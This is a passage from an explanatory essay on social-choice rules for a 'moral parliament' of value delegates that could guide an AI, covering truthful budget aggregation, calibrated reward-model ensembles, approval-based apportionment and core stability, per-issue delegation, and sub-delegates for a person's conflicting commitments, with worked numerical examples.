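With three or more delegates, the separate medians may not add up to 100%, so Freeman and colleagues start all the phantoms at zero and raise them until the medians do. A person can't gain from a false report, even though it can change where the phantoms stop. With the phantoms held still, a false report can only push the result away from the person's ideal. The phantoms' movement may then bring it back, but never by more than the false report pushed it away.

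### What truthful rules cost

Moving-phantom rules differ in how the phantoms rise, and this affects who gets the seats. Independent Markets, which Freeman and colleagues proposed, raises the phantoms together and keeps them evenly spaced. Util raises each phantom all the way to 100% before starting the next. *Social Welfare in Budget Aggregation* (Cembrano, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) introduced UtilProp, which also raises the phantoms one after another but stops each at its own place on an evenly spaced scale.

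The rules give these results in the animal-welfare example. A person's satisfaction is the share of seats allocated as she wants. It is calculated by taking, for each delegate, the smaller of the share she wants that delegate to have and the share the delegate gets, then adding these up.

| Rule | Seats for A, B and animal welfare | Satisfaction of the 60 who favour A | Satisfaction of the 40 who favour B | Average satisfaction |
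|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of honest reports | 48, 32, 20 | 68% | 52% | 61.6% |
| Independent Markets | 48, 32, 20 | 68% | 52% | 61.6% |
| UtilProp | 60, 20, 20 | 80% | 40% | 64.0% |
| Util | 80, 0, 20 | 100% | 20% | 68.0% |

Util always achieves the highest possible average satisfaction, but here it does so by leaving B without a seat. Freeman and colleagues give a starker example, in which 100 voters want everything for one option, 99 want everything for another, and the 99 get nothing. UtilProp is proportional, and Cembrano and colleagues prove that it always gives at least as much average satisfaction as any other proportional moving-phantom rule. Yet here it takes the animal-welfare seats entirely from the minority's share. The 60 people who favour A get 60 seats for A, and the other 40 people have to split the remaining seats between B and animal welfare. If the parliament is meant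 to protect minorities, Independent Markets seems the better choice here, despite its lower average satisfaction.

Cembrano and colleagues also worked out how much proportionality can reduce average satisfaction in the worst case. With *m* delegates, the highest possible average can be up to (√*m* + 1) ÷ 2 times what the best proportional rule achieves. This is 1.37 for three delegates and 2 for nine, so a small chamber limits the loss. With *n* people and no limit on the number of delegates, the ratio is at most *n* ÷ (2√*n* − 1), or about 5.3 for 100 people. It reaches that when ten people want everything to go to the same delegate and each of the other 90 wants everything to go to a delegate no one else supports. UtilProp meets both bounds.

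Truthful and proportional rules can also miss a division that would be better for some voters and worse for none. In one of Freeman and colleagues' examples, three voters want to divide a budget as 0-50-50, 50-50-0 and 90-0-10, and Independent Markets returns 40-40-20. A division of 40-50-10 would be better for the second voter and equally good for the other two. Cembrano and colleagues cite a proof by Brandt and others that no truthful and proportional rule can always avoid this problem.

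A third drawback is that the result can be far from the average of honest reports, which *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees* (2022) uses as its standard of fairness. If 70 people want 60% for A and 30 want 20%, Independent Markets gives A 60%, although the honest average is 48%. The rule spares people from having to work out a strategy and doesn't penalise the honest, but here it gives the same result that strategic voters would have reached under plain averaging. Rules outside the moving-phantom class won't help much. De Berg, Freeman and colleagues (2024), in *Truthful Budget Aggregation*, found other truthful rules, but proved that the known limits on fairness apply to every truthful rule that treats voters alike and options alike and responds smoothly to changes in the reports.

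Cembrano and colleagues use a stricter standard of fairness, calling a result decomposable if it can be divided into equal personal shares, each supporting only options that get no more than that person wants. They prove that no rule that treats all delegates alike is both decomposable and truthful.

*Discrete Budget Aggregation* (Schmidt-Kraepelin, Suksompong and Utke, 2025) shows that rounding the result of Independent Markets to whole seats by Hamilton's method makes misreporting worthwhile again. If people may report fractions but seats must be whole, and there are three or more delegates, any truthful rule that can produce every possible division must follow one person's wishes. Truthful rules do exist if each person's ideal must also be in whole seats. In a ten-seat chamber, each person would divide ten seats among the delegates, much as a Swiss voter fills as many lines as the canton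 has seats. The Swiss simply add up the votes, however, so exaggeration can still help a voter there. Letting delegates cast fractional votes avoids the problem of whole seats.

These guarantees all assume that people care about how close the seat shares are to their ideal, but in a parliament people usually care about the decisions. If A has 49% of the seats and decides nothing under majority vote, two more percentage points would let it decide everything. Someone who prefers A's full programme to B's would then want A to have more seats than her ideal division gives it, and none of these rules removes her reason to exaggerate her support for A.

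### Matching the split of opinion on each question

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) takes another approach, without personal weights. It trains a small ensemble of reward models and gives each model a weight. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for any two replies to a prompt, the total weight of the models that prefer the first reply equals the share of people who prefer it. The method doesn't sort people into clusters or need a record of who gave which answer. An AI could pick a model at random, in proportion to the weights, and answer as that model prefers.

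A calibrated ensemble can give influence to people like Dana, who side with A on economic questions and B on social ones and have no influence under fractional assignment. Suppose a population has 40 members of A, 40 members of B and 20 people like Dana, so that 60% side with A on economic questions and 40% on social questions. Fractional assignment gives A and B 50 seats each, so each side has an even chance on every question. No weights on A and B alone can match both percentages. The ensemble needs at least one model with Dana's combination of views. For example, it could give weights of 0.4 to A, 0.4 to B and 0.2 to Dana's model. Each additional person like Dana would then shift the odds her way on both subjects.

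The ensemble can be small. Halpern and colleagues imagine drawing *k* people at random and giving each a model with equal weight. On a question where a share *p* of the population prefers the first reply, the expected squared error is *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *k*, which is at most 1 ÷ (4*k*). With 25 models, this is at most 0.01, so the ensemble's split is typically off by ten percentage points or less. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, even with a single prompt and full knowledge of how people divide over every pair of replies.

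In practice nobody can see people's complete preferences, so the researchers build the ensemble one model at a time. They train the first model on the observed shares and each later model on the remaining errors, recalculating all the weights after each step. They tested ensembles of eight models, each based on the language model Llama-3-8B, on four datasets.

| Dataset | Pairs of replies | Source of the judgments | Judgments per pair | Average size of the majority |
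|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | People | 4.0 | 63% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | Scores from models | 10 | 76% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | People | 3.5 | 74% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | People | 7.56 | 84% |

The researchers compared the ensembles with an ideal single model that always picks the reply most people prefer. If 63% of people prefer a reply, that model in effect predicts 100%, so its squared error is 0.37², or about 0.14. On prompts not used in training, two to four models were enough to beat the ideal single model on all four datasets, and the gains tapered off at around six. The models in an ensemble also ranked replies differently from one another, but they differed less on the Reddit data.

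The comparison puts the single model at a disadvantage because it has to give all-or-nothing answers. An ordinary reward model, which predicts probabilities, could also match a 63% split. The experiments show that several firm opinions match a divided population better than one firm opinion can, but not whether any of the models resembles a real person's outlook.

Calibration can't guarantee that either. A population of Danas and Erics can produce the same splits as one of ordinary members of A and B, so an ensemble with one model for A and one for B could be perfectly calibrated to the first population even though nobody in it holds either model's views. Halpern and colleagues accept this ambiguity and don't try to recover the real mixture of preferences. This hardly matters for a lottery on separate questions, since Dana's side has the right chance of winning each time. But in a parliament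 that bargains across questions, Dana and Eric would again have no delegate to propose the package they want.

Small minorities also risk losing the model that represents them. Halpern and colleagues prove that a designer can remove the models that disagree most with the population without losing much calibration. They intend this as protection against extreme views, but the test measures only how often a model disagrees with people in general, so a small minority's model could be removed even if the minority's views are reasonable. Members of that minority could not easily notice the removal, because people aren't told which model represents them.

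## Supporting several delegates or choosing one for each issue

Fixed weights may require more detail than a person can give. She may be sure that two delegates would both represent her well, without knowing whether she leans 60% or 70% towards one of them. A parliament can let her name every delegate she accepts and use a voting rule to decide where her share goes. Someone else may know exactly which delegate she wants on each issue, but want a different one for taxes than for abortion. A parliament can let her name one delegate for each issue.

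### Naming every acceptable delegate

*Approval-Based Apportionment* (Brill, Gölz and colleagues, 2019) presents the first arrangement, supporting several delegates, for elections in which voters may approve more than one party. In a parliament of value delegates, each person lists the delegates she accepts, and the rule divides a fixed number of seats among the delegates, each of whom may hold any number. A person's satisfaction is the number of seats held by delegates on her list, however those seats are split among them.

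In an example with 100 people and three delegates, A and B are opponents, and C has a programme that many people on both sides could accept.

| People | Delegates they accept |
|---|---|
| 20 | A only |
| 20 | B only |
| 30 | A and C |
| 30 | B and C |

The best-studied rule for this task is Proportional Approval Voting (PAV), which the Danish mathematician Thorvald Thiele proposed in 1895. If *u* of the seats go to delegates a person accepts, she contributes

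1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*u*

points, and PAV picks the allocation with the most points in total. A person's first accepted seat is worth a full point and her tenth only a tenth of one, so the rule favours people who have little so far.

With ten seats, PAV gives four to A, four to B and two to C. Moving one seat from A to C would lower the total score. The 20 people who accept only A would go from four accepted seats to three and lose a quarter of a point each, or 5 points together. The 30 who accept B and C would go from six to seven and gain a seventh of a point each, or about 4.3 together. The score of the 30 who accept both A and C wouldn't change. Moving a seat from C to A would also lower the total, by one point.

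### Core stability

PAV always produces a core-stable parliament. A group of people deserves the same share of the seats as its share of the population, rounded down to a whole number of seats. A parliament is core-stable if no group, using only the seats it deserves, could give each of its members more accepted seats than she has now. A parliament with ten seats for C is not core-stable, because the 20 people who accept only A deserve two seats. They could give both to A and have two accepted seats each instead of none.

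Core stability allows a group to object even if no single delegate is acceptable to all its members. This makes it a demanding standard, and a useful one for people with mixed values, who may share interests but favour different delegates.

Brill and colleagues' proof that PAV meets the standard counts what each seat adds to the score. If a person has *u* accepted seats, removing any one of them costs 1/*u* points, so her *u* seats account for one point between them. Over *n* people, the *k* seats of the parliament therefore account for at most *n* points, and at least one seat accounts for no more than *n*/*k*. Now suppose a group of *s* people could object by proposing *t* seats. It must be large enough to deserve them, so *s*/*t* is at least *n*/*k*. Every member would have more accepted seats under the proposal than she has now, and it follows that an extra seat for one of the proposed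 delegates would add at least *s*/*t* points on average. Swapping the parliament's least valuable seat for the best of these would raise the score. But PAV had already chosen the highest score, so there can be no such group. (Ties need a further step.)

The argument requires that a delegate who already has seats can always take another. In an ordinary committee election, each candidate is one person and can take only one seat. Peters (2025) proved in *The Core of Approval-Based Committee Elections with Few Seats* that PAV can still find a core-stable committee of up to eight members. Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Edge of Core (Non-)Emptiness* that it can fail with nine. In December 2025, they still described the question of whether every such election has a core-stable committee as a major open problem.

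A committee in the core always exists, according to a proof in *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* (Becker, Greger and Peters, 2026). Their rule selects a committee together with a set of imaginary payments. Each person has one unit of money, pays only for members she accepts, and keeps a reserve at least as large as her largest payment. No member receives more than *n*/*k*, the number of people per seat, and the supporters of any losing candidate have less than *n*/*k* in reserve between them. Suppose *s* people wanted to replace the committee with *t* candidates. Let each of them pay what she already pays for the candidates who stay, and her whole reserve for each new one she accepts. Since she accepts more of the *t* candidates than of the old committee, she pays at least one unit, so the group pays at least *s*. But the *t* candidates together receive less than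 *t* × *n*/*k*, so the group is too small to deserve *t* seats.

The rule and the proof came from a long interactive session with the AI model GPT-6 Astra, and the researchers report that the main theorem has been checked in Lean, a program for verifying proofs. Epoch AI's *The Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections*, an entry in a collection of open problems, now lists the question as solved. The result means that parliaments that seat individuals, such as Freedman's jury of personal models, can also be core-stable, and Becker and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a core-stable committee in a reasonable time.

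### Dividing the seats exactly

If delegates can cast fractional votes, the seats can be divided into shares of any size, and each of the *n* people controls 1/*n* of the total. *Funding Public Projects* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2020) calls a division decomposable if one can trace every person's 1/*n* to delegates she accepts. This test is simpler than the one for people who report ideal seat shares, because each person states only whom she accepts. In the example, a decomposable division can give C anywhere from 0% to 60% of the seats, depending on where the 60 flexible people's shares go.

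Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017), in *Fair mixing*, add a condition called average fair share. A person's satisfaction is the percentage of seats held by delegates that person accepts. If the members of a group all accept at least one delegate in common, their average satisfaction must be at least the group's percentage of the population. The 60 people who accept C must therefore average at least 60%, which requires C to get at least 20% of the seats.

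The Nash product rule meets this condition in every election. It chooses the division that maximises the product of everyone's satisfaction. (The economist John Nash used the same product in his theory of bargaining, though there the parties bargain over outcomes and here the rule only hands out seats.) Let *x* be the share that A and B each get, so that C gets 1 − 2*x*. The 40 people who accept one delegate have satisfaction *x*, and the 60 who accept two have 1 − *x*. The rule maximises

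*x*⁴⁰ × (1 − *x*)⁶⁰,

which is largest when *x* = 0.4. A and B get 40% each and C gets 20%, the same proportions as PAV's four, four and two seats.

Brandl and colleagues prove that this division is always decomposable. Each person's share goes to the delegates she accepts, in proportion to their final seats. Someone who accepts A and C gives two thirds of her share to A and one third to C. A therefore gets 20% of the seats from people who accept only A and another 20% (two thirds of 30%) from those who accept A and C, which makes 40%. People could also reach this result without a central calculation. If those who accept two delegates begin by splitting their shares equally, A, B and C have 35%, 35% and 30%. If each person then repeatedly divides her share again in proportion to what her delegates have, the figures become about 36%, 36% and 28%, then 37%, 37% and 26%, and gradually approach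 40%, 40% and 20%.

Two other rules send much more to C, which in the example receives the shares of all 60 flexible people. The conditional utilitarian rule gives each person's share to whichever of her accepted delegates the most people accept. *Approximately Fair and Population Consistent Budget Division via Simple Payment Schemes* (Aziz, Lederer and colleagues, 2024) proposes the maximum payment rule, which works in rounds. Each round finds the delegate accepted by the most people who have not yet given away their shares, and those people all give their whole shares to that delegate.

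| Rule | Seats for A, B and C | Satisfaction of people who accept one delegate | Satisfaction of people who accept two | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal fixed splits | 35%, 35%, 30% | 35% | 65% | 53% |
| Nash product | 40%, 40%, 20% | 40% | 60% | 52% |
| Maximum payment or conditional utilitarian | 20%, 20%, 60% | 20% | 80% | 56% |
| Everything to the most accepted delegate | 0%, 0%, 100% | 0% | 100% | 60% |

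The last rule has the highest average but leaves 40 people unrepresented. The others all satisfy average fair share here, so that condition alone doesn't determine how many seats C should have.

Equal splits waste seats in some populations, though they look reasonable in the table. Suppose one person accepts A and D and another accepts only A. Splitting the first person's share equally gives D a quarter of the seats. Moving those seats to A would satisfy the second person fully without making the first any less satisfied.

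### Whether flexible people pay for their flexibility

Under every rule in the table, people who accept two delegates are more satisfied than people who accept one. Part of this difference is arithmetic, because a person who accepts more delegates is easier to satisfy, so a high score doesn't mean that the rule favored her.

Compared with equal splits, the Nash product rule moves five percentage points of satisfaction from flexible people to the rest. The product grows when people with low satisfaction gain, even if people with high satisfaction lose the same amount. So the rule sends most of a flexible person's share to A or B, where it also serves people who accept only that delegate. Average fair share limits this shift by requiring that the 60 people who accept C get an average of at least 60%, which is exactly what they get.

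C gets the fewest seats even though more people accept C than accept either of the others. This result is harder to defend if the flexible people prefer C, and they can't express that preference on a ballot that records only which delegates they accept.

The result is similar when one more person joins the population. Suppose the parliament has one seat per person and allows fractional seats. If the newcomer accepts only A, the Nash product rule raises the number of seats held by delegates she accepts from 40 to about 41.6. If she accepts A and C, the number rises from 60 to about 61.4. Brandl and colleagues prove that a newcomer always adds at least her own seat to the delegates she accepts. Here she adds more in both cases, because the rule also redirects some of other people's shares to those delegates. She adds slightly less when she accepts both A and C, but delegates she accepts already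 hold more seats before she joins.

A flexible person does worse by listing every delegate she accepts. If one of the people who accept A and C lists only C, her real satisfaction rises from 60% to about 61.3%. A already has plenty of support from people who accept nobody else, so she loses little by withdrawing her own, and the rule can now represent her only by giving seats to C. If all 60 flexible people did this, C would get 60% of the seats and their satisfaction would be 80%. Brandl and colleagues warn more generally that people can gain by hiding their approval of popular options.

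No rule avoids the problem without giving something up. Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin cite a proof that no rule can do all three of the following: reward honesty, guarantee everyone at least 1/*n*, and always avoid the kind of waste that equal splits produce. A similar conflict arises with whole seats. *Strategyproofness and Proportionality in Party-Approval Multiwinner Elections* (2022) shows that, for many sizes of parliament, no rule that treats voters alike can both reward honesty and meet even a weak standard of representation.

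The conditional utilitarian rule lacks only the avoidance of waste, and nobody can gain by lying under it. In the example, it gives flexible people the 80% that they could otherwise get only by lying together. The people who accept only one delegate drop to 20%, the minimum that their numbers guarantee. Aziz, Lederer and colleagues also show that in large populations the rule can fall very far short of average fair share for some groups, while the maximum payment rule always provides at least half of what that condition requires.

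They also have practical complaints about the Nash product rule. Its shares can be irrational numbers, which a parliament can only approximate, and a layperson can't easily check them. A delegate's share can also fall when one more person accepts her. Members of the public could work through the maximum payment rule by hand, which matters if they are supposed to trust the parliament.

However, the maximum payment rule can miss chances for people to cooperate, because it stops counting them once they have used up their shares. Brill and colleagues give an example with 16 people and 16 seats. Eight people accept a central delegate, M. Four of these also accept L, and the other four also accept R. Three more people accept L and L2, and one accepts only L2. Another three accept R and R2, and one accepts only R2. The rule gives M eight seats. With M's supporters out of the count, L2 still has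 four supporters but L has only three of its original seven, so L2 gets four seats, and R2 gets four in the same way. But the 14 people who accept two delegates deserve 14 seats. If they gave four to M and five each to L and R, each of them would have one more seat held by a delegate they accept.

Rounding can also make a fair division unfair. In another of Brill and colleagues' examples, six people share six seats, and one of them accepts two delegates to whom the Nash product rule gives about 10% each, which together is more than her one sixth. But each delegate's share is too small for a whole seat, so both get none and she has no representation. PAV avoids this because it works with whole seats from the start. Even so, Gölz and Yaghoubizade (2026), in a later paper also called *Approval-Based Apportionment*, find that dividing whole seats among parties resembles exact division more than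 it resembles electing individuals.

All of these rules assume that a person who accepts a delegate accepts her on every issue. This works well enough for Carl, the centrist, if some delegate proposes the middle option he wants, but not for Dana, who agrees with A about economics and with B about social questions. If A and B are the only delegates and Dana accepts both, every possible parliament counts as satisfying her completely, so her vote has no effect under PAV or the Nash product rule. If she accepts only one, her whole vote goes to that delegate, as under hard assignment.

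### A different delegate for each issue

Dana's difficulty disappears if she can give A's delegate her vote on economic questions and B's delegate her vote on social ones. The idea comes from liquid democracy, in which people vote themselves or pass their vote to a representative, and can choose a different representative for each subject. Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin think liquid democracy suits frequent decisions with low stakes. A parliament that guides an AI would probably face many such decisions.

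In the earlier population of 40 members of A, 40 members of B and 20 people like Dana, A's delegate casts 60 of the 100 votes on economic questions and 40 on social ones, and B's delegate casts the rest. Under majority vote, Dana wins every time, while the members of A and B each win half the time. If the parliament draws lots in proportion to votes, Dana has a 60% chance on every question, and one more person like her would raise it to 60.4%. Splitting her vote equally between the two delegates would have given neither side an advantage on any question. Dana doesn't need a delegate of her own for this, so the chamber can stay small.

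People with simpler views have no extra work. A member of A can name one delegate for everything, and Dana can name A as her default and B for social questions. She can also divide her vote more finely, for instance by choosing A on wages and B on trade.

But somebody has to decide which issue a question belongs to. Suppose A's delegate supports a proposal for paid parental leave and B's opposes it. The proposal passes by 60 votes to 40 if the parliament files it under economics but fails by 40 to 60 if it is filed under family life, so whoever classifies it decides the outcome. Dana could prevent that by naming a delegate for that proposal, if she hears about it in time. The parliament could also divide her vote equally whenever a question falls under two headings, which here would produce a tie.

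### Choices that contradict each other

A delegate with a whole programme can make sure that its parts fit together, whereas a person who picks parts from several programmes may end up with demands that cannot all be met together.

Suppose the parliament votes on three proposals: to spend more on welfare, to cut taxes, and to ban new borrowing. It can afford any two of them but not all three. A's delegate supports the spending and the ban but not the tax cut. B's delegate supports the tax cut and the ban but not the spending. Each delegate's programme is affordable, but a person who trusts A on welfare, B on taxes, and either of them on borrowing supports all three proposals, which the parliament can't afford together.

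There are several ways to repair her ballot:

- The parliament can bundle connected questions, so that she must choose one delegate for the whole budget. This guarantees a consistent ballot, but if the bundles grow large enough she is back with one delegate for everything.
- She can rank her choices. If welfare comes first, borrowing second and taxes third, her vote supports the spending and the ban, and the parliament ignores her choice on taxes.
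- The parliament can look for the affordable programme that differs least from what she asked for. Here she could drop any one of the three proposals, so it would still need to know which matters to her least.
- It can show her the conflict and ask. This respects her judgment best but takes the most time, and few people would want to answer such questions every day.

The parliament's decisions may be inconsistent even if every ballot is consistent. Suppose a third of the votes follow A's programme, a third follow B's, and the last third support both the spending and the tax cut and would borrow to pay for them. Each proposal has a two-thirds majority, so the parliament approves a budget that it can't afford. This can also happen when each person has a single delegate, because it results from voting separately on connected questions.

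The parliament could vote on the questions one at a time and let earlier decisions bind later ones. If it starts with spending and taxes, it will have to borrow. If it starts with the ban and the tax cut, it can't spend more on welfare. Each order leads the parliament to overrule a different majority, so the person who sets the order has a lot of power. Alternatively, the delegates could vote on whole budgets. None of the three budgets in this example has a majority, so the delegates would have to bargain, and a person who divided her vote among them has nobody to bargain for her whole position.

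### Votes that nobody can trade

The original moral parliament relied on delegates trading votes across questions. A delegate who holds Dana's vote only on economics can't trade it for anything on social questions, and has no reason to.

This can leave her worse off. Suppose there are 40 members of A, 20 members of B, 25 people like Dana, and 15 like Eric, who sides with B on economics and with A on social questions. The parliament has one economic and one social question to decide. A's side wins the economic question by 65 to 35, as Dana wants, and the social question by 55 to 45, as Eric wants. But suppose Dana's group cares three times as much about the social question, and Eric's group three times as much about the economic one. Both groups would be better off if Dana's voted with B on economics and Eric's voted with B on the social question. B's side would then win both questions by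 60 to 40.

Delegates who represented all of Dana's and all of Eric's views could make that deal, but no delegate can make it when Dana and Eric choose a delegate for each issue. A's delegate holds Dana's economic vote and Eric's social vote, and has no reason to trade them because both already help A win. B's delegate would welcome the deal, since B's side would win both questions, but doesn't hold the votes it requires.

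The restriction also protects Dana, because A's delegate might otherwise trade her economic vote for something that only A's members want. A deal that is good for Dana and Eric can also be bad for other people, and in this case A's members would lose on both questions.

One remedy is to let people show how much each issue matters to them by dividing two points between the two questions. Suppose the members of A and B put one point on each, while Dana and Eric put one and a half on the question they care about more and half a point on the other. A's side wins the economic question by 52.5 points to 42.5, and B's side wins the social one by 57.5 to 47.5. Dana now gets what she wants on both. Eric gets neither, because fewer people share his views, whereas the trade would have given him the question he cared about most. Points let people express priorities without bargaining, but they don't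 reproduce the bargains people would have struck. They also encourage tactical voting, because a person does best to put her points where she expects a close vote, even if she cares more about the other question.

Dana could also have a personal agent, perhaps an AI model of her views, with permission to trade her votes across issues. The delegates for each issue would still argue for their positions, and her agent would decide when to depart from them. This would make deals possible again, but the chamber would no longer be small. In a simpler version, Dana would set conditions in advance, such as allowing A's delegate to give up her economic vote only in return for a vote for her side on a social question she has listed. The delegates would then need to find people with matching conditions, such as Eric.

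None of this helps Omar. Choosing by issue works for Dana because her values don't conflict within any single issue. Omar's two commitments conflict over welfare, so whichever delegate he chooses for that issue will argue for one commitment and vote against the other.

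## Sub-delegates for the conflicting commitments within one person

A parliament can treat one person as a small group by giving each of his conflicting commitments a sub-delegate. Omar could have one for his belief in a decent living for everyone and another for his belief that people may keep what they earn. The two could settle their differences in an inner committee that casts one vote for him, or sit separately in the common parliament, each with part of his weight.

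### A person as a committee

Rational choice theorists usually consider groups more difficult than individuals, because a group may have no consistent ranking of outcomes, whereas an individual's choices should reveal a single set of values. In *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?*, Kavka (1991) calls this assumption commonplace and questions it. Someone who acts on each of her values in turn can end up with a result that suits none of them. For example, Omar might pledge a large donation one evening and cancel it the next morning, paying a fee each time, although a small monthly donation would have served both of his beliefs better.

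The philosopher Isaac Levi argues in *Conflict and Social Agency* (1982) that a rational person can act while such a conflict remains unresolved. He discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a son torn between devotion to his mother and the Free French cause. Sartre treated the son's decision as resolving the conflict. Levi disagrees, because the son can join the Resistance without concluding that this is best, all things considered.

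Levi applies the same idea to a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. In the first choice, a person can take $1 million for certain, or a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, he can take an 11% chance of $1 million or a 10% chance of $5 million. Both choices depend on whether the first million is worth more than ten times as much to him as the next four. If it is, he should take the certain million and then the 11% chance. If it is worth less, he should take the gamble on $5 million both times. Yet many prudent people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. Levi suggests that such a person may not have settled on a ratio, and so compares the worst outcomes instead, then the second-worst if the worst are equal. A designer who fitted one consistent set of values to his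 choices would misrepresent his values.

In *Hard Choices*, Levi (1986) develops this into a general theory in which a rational act need only be "admissible", not optimal. Roughly, an option is admissible if it ranks first under at least one of the weightings of her values that a person hasn't ruled out. Levi applies the same standard to groups. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem assumes that a society must combine its members' rankings into a single ranking before it chooses, and Levi replies that a society, like a person, may sometimes choose without a single ranking.

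Economists' multi-self models give each "self" within a person its own utility function (a score for every outcome) and combine the scores into a choice. These models can explain behaviour that no single ranking could. For example, Omar might prefer a modest benefit to a tax cut when those are the only options, but prefer the tax cut when a generous benefit is also available.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, proposed in 2019 that an AI could build one utility function for a person out of their partial preferences. A partial preference compares situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich or poor. The AI would group similar preferences, extend them to new situations, weight them by strength and add them up. It would also consider meta-preferences, or preferences about what to prefer, such as wishing to be more generous. According to *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's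 "Research Agenda v0.9"*, a sympathetic critique, the AI would start at the highest meta-level and update its procedure after finishing each level. It would combine different people's utility functions only afterwards, which Armstrong discusses separately in *Combining individual preference utility functions*. If a person's partial preferences are treated as sub-delegates, his proposal adds up their scores instead of having them bargain.

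Adding up weighted scores can make Omar's vote depend on very small differences in weight. Suppose his commitment to a decent living gives scores of 10 to generous benefits, 6 to a modest scheme and 1 to a tax cut, while his commitment to keeping one's earnings gives 1, 6 and 10. The modest scheme has the highest total only if the first commitment's weight is between 0.44 and 0.56. At 0.57, Omar's whole vote goes to generous benefits. Newberry and Ord similarly criticize adding up the scores of moral theories because it tends to select extreme options.

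Bargaining is less sensitive to small errors. At a weight of 0.57, a lottery between the two favourites is worth about 6.1 to the first sub-delegate and 4.9 to the second. Both would do better by agreeing to choose the modest scheme nine times out of ten and generous benefits one time in ten, which is worth 6.4 and 5.5 respectively.

### What Kira sends to the common parliament

Newberry and Ord's example of Kira, a diner, shows that much depends on where the conflict is settled. She has 40% credence in the human-welfare view, 30% in the vertebrate view, 10% in the all-animals view and 20% in the no-pork view. Kira is unsure which view is right, whereas Omar accepts both of his commitments, but the same arithmetic works if his weights replace her credences.

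Suppose Kira belongs to a group of 100 people whose kitchen will cook one dish. Of these, 45 want pork pie, 35 want lentil curry, and 20 have exactly Kira's doubts. An inner committee could follow her favourite theory and vote for the pork pie, or choose the option most likely to be permissible, which is the linguine, with a 50% chance. It could also draw lots, which gives every view a chance of winning, or bargain, which Newberry and Ord expect to lead to the curry. The table assumes that the no-pork view, which permits both the linguine and the curry, divides its weight equally between them.

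| Arrangement | What each Kira sends | Total votes for pork pie, linguine and curry |
|---|---|---|
| Inner committee follows her favourite theory | One vote for pork pie | 65, 0, 35 |
| Inner committee picks the option most likely to be permissible | One vote for linguine | 45, 20, 35 |
| Inner committee draws lots | One vote, with chances of 40%, 40% and 20% | 53, 8, 39 on average |
| Inner committee bargains | One vote for curry | 45, 0, 55 |
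| Separately seated sub-delegates, without bargaining | 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 of a vote | 53, 8, 39 |

If the dish with the most votes wins, the group eats pork pie unless the inner committees bargain. Separate seats and inner lotteries give the same averages, but with lotteries the number of Kiras who vote for pork pie would typically range from about four to twelve.

Sub-delegates seated separately could also bargain in the common parliament, but bargaining might achieve little here. The human-welfare sub-delegates bring the pork pie's total to 53 votes, so under majority vote its supporters have no reason to compromise. Within each Kira, the same view had only 40% of the weight and might have had to compromise. An inner committee can therefore reach a compromise that is lost if her sub-delegates enter the parliament separately and join larger blocs.

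Conversely, a view with 10% of one person's weight may lose every decision within that person, but if many people share it, its sub-delegates could decide a close vote in the common parliament.

### When separate seats change nothing

Giving every commitment its own seat often produces the same result as fractional assignment. If the sub-delegates of one type are interchangeable and always vote the same way, their combined votes equal the sum of everyone's weights for that type, which is also the number of votes a shared delegate would have under fractional assignment. In the earlier animal-welfare example, a hundred sub-delegates with a fifth of a vote each would cast the same 20 votes as one shared delegate, so a designer would gain nothing by running a hundred AI agents instead of one. Omar's two half-votes would also cancel each other out, just as Dana's did.

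Separate seats can produce different results from fractional assignment if sub-delegates of the same type want different things. Suppose each of 100 people gives half their weight to a decent living for everyone and half to letting people keep what they earn. For 60 of them, a decent living means public housing, and for the other 40 it means cash benefits. Under fractional assignment, a shared delegate who follows the 60 casts 50 votes for housing, and the other delegate casts 50 for doing neither. With separate seats, the votes are 30 for housing, 20 for cash and 50 for neither. In a lottery, this gives cash benefits a 20% chance instead of none. But if the option with the most votes wins, doing neither beats housing 50 to 30 instead of tying with it. So sub-delegates who represent people more exactly may also need to agree on a joint plan.

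A second difference appears if sub-delegates can save their votes for the issues they care about. Suppose a person gives a weight of 0.8 to A's outlook and 0.2 to animal welfare, and the parliament has ten questions, two of them about farm animals. At one vote per question, she has ten votes, eight for A's sub-delegate and two for the animal-welfare sub-delegate. The animal-welfare sub-delegate could cast a whole vote on each of the two farm-animal questions, and A's sub-delegate could cast one on each of the other eight. She would then cast a full vote on every question, and her concern for animals would no longer affect her vote on taxes. Newberry and Ord see a similar advantage in a parliament that handles several decisions together, because delegates can use their bargaining power where they think most is at stake.

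A shared delegate could also save votes, but she would have to use them on the same questions for all her supporters. Separate sub-delegates could follow each person's priorities, using one person's votes on farming and another's on wild animals. This won't help Omar when both of his sub-delegates care most about the same question, such as welfare. If each person can cast at most one vote per question, his sub-delegates will each cast half a vote on welfare and cancel each other out again.

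Omar's two sub-delegates could still make a deal across two questions, which would not happen under fractional assignment. Suppose one proposal would raise unemployment benefits and another would let the government take private land for cheap housing. His decent-living sub-delegate favours both proposals but cares three times as much about benefits. His other sub-delegate opposes both but cares three times as much about land. If each gives way on the question it cares less about, Omar casts a whole vote for higher benefits and a whole vote against taking land.

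If 40 people firmly support both proposals, 40 firmly oppose both and 20 are like Omar, each proposal would tie at 50 to 50 without the deal. With the deal, benefits pass by 60 to 40 and the land proposal fails by the same margin. If each sub-delegate values its more important question at 3 and the other at 1, the deal is worth 3 to each, compared with an average of 2 if coin flips broke the ties. Under fractional assignment, the shared delegates would also hold Omar's two half-votes, but they would have no reason to make this trade if most of their supporters care equally about both questions and they follow those supporters.

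An inner committee could reach the same agreement and would be better placed to enforce it. If Omar's sub-delegates have separate seats, the one for decent living might get a better offer from another person's sub-delegate and break the deal. Separate seats give sub-delegates more trading partners but make a person's two commitments less dependent on each other.

### One unit for each person, however divided

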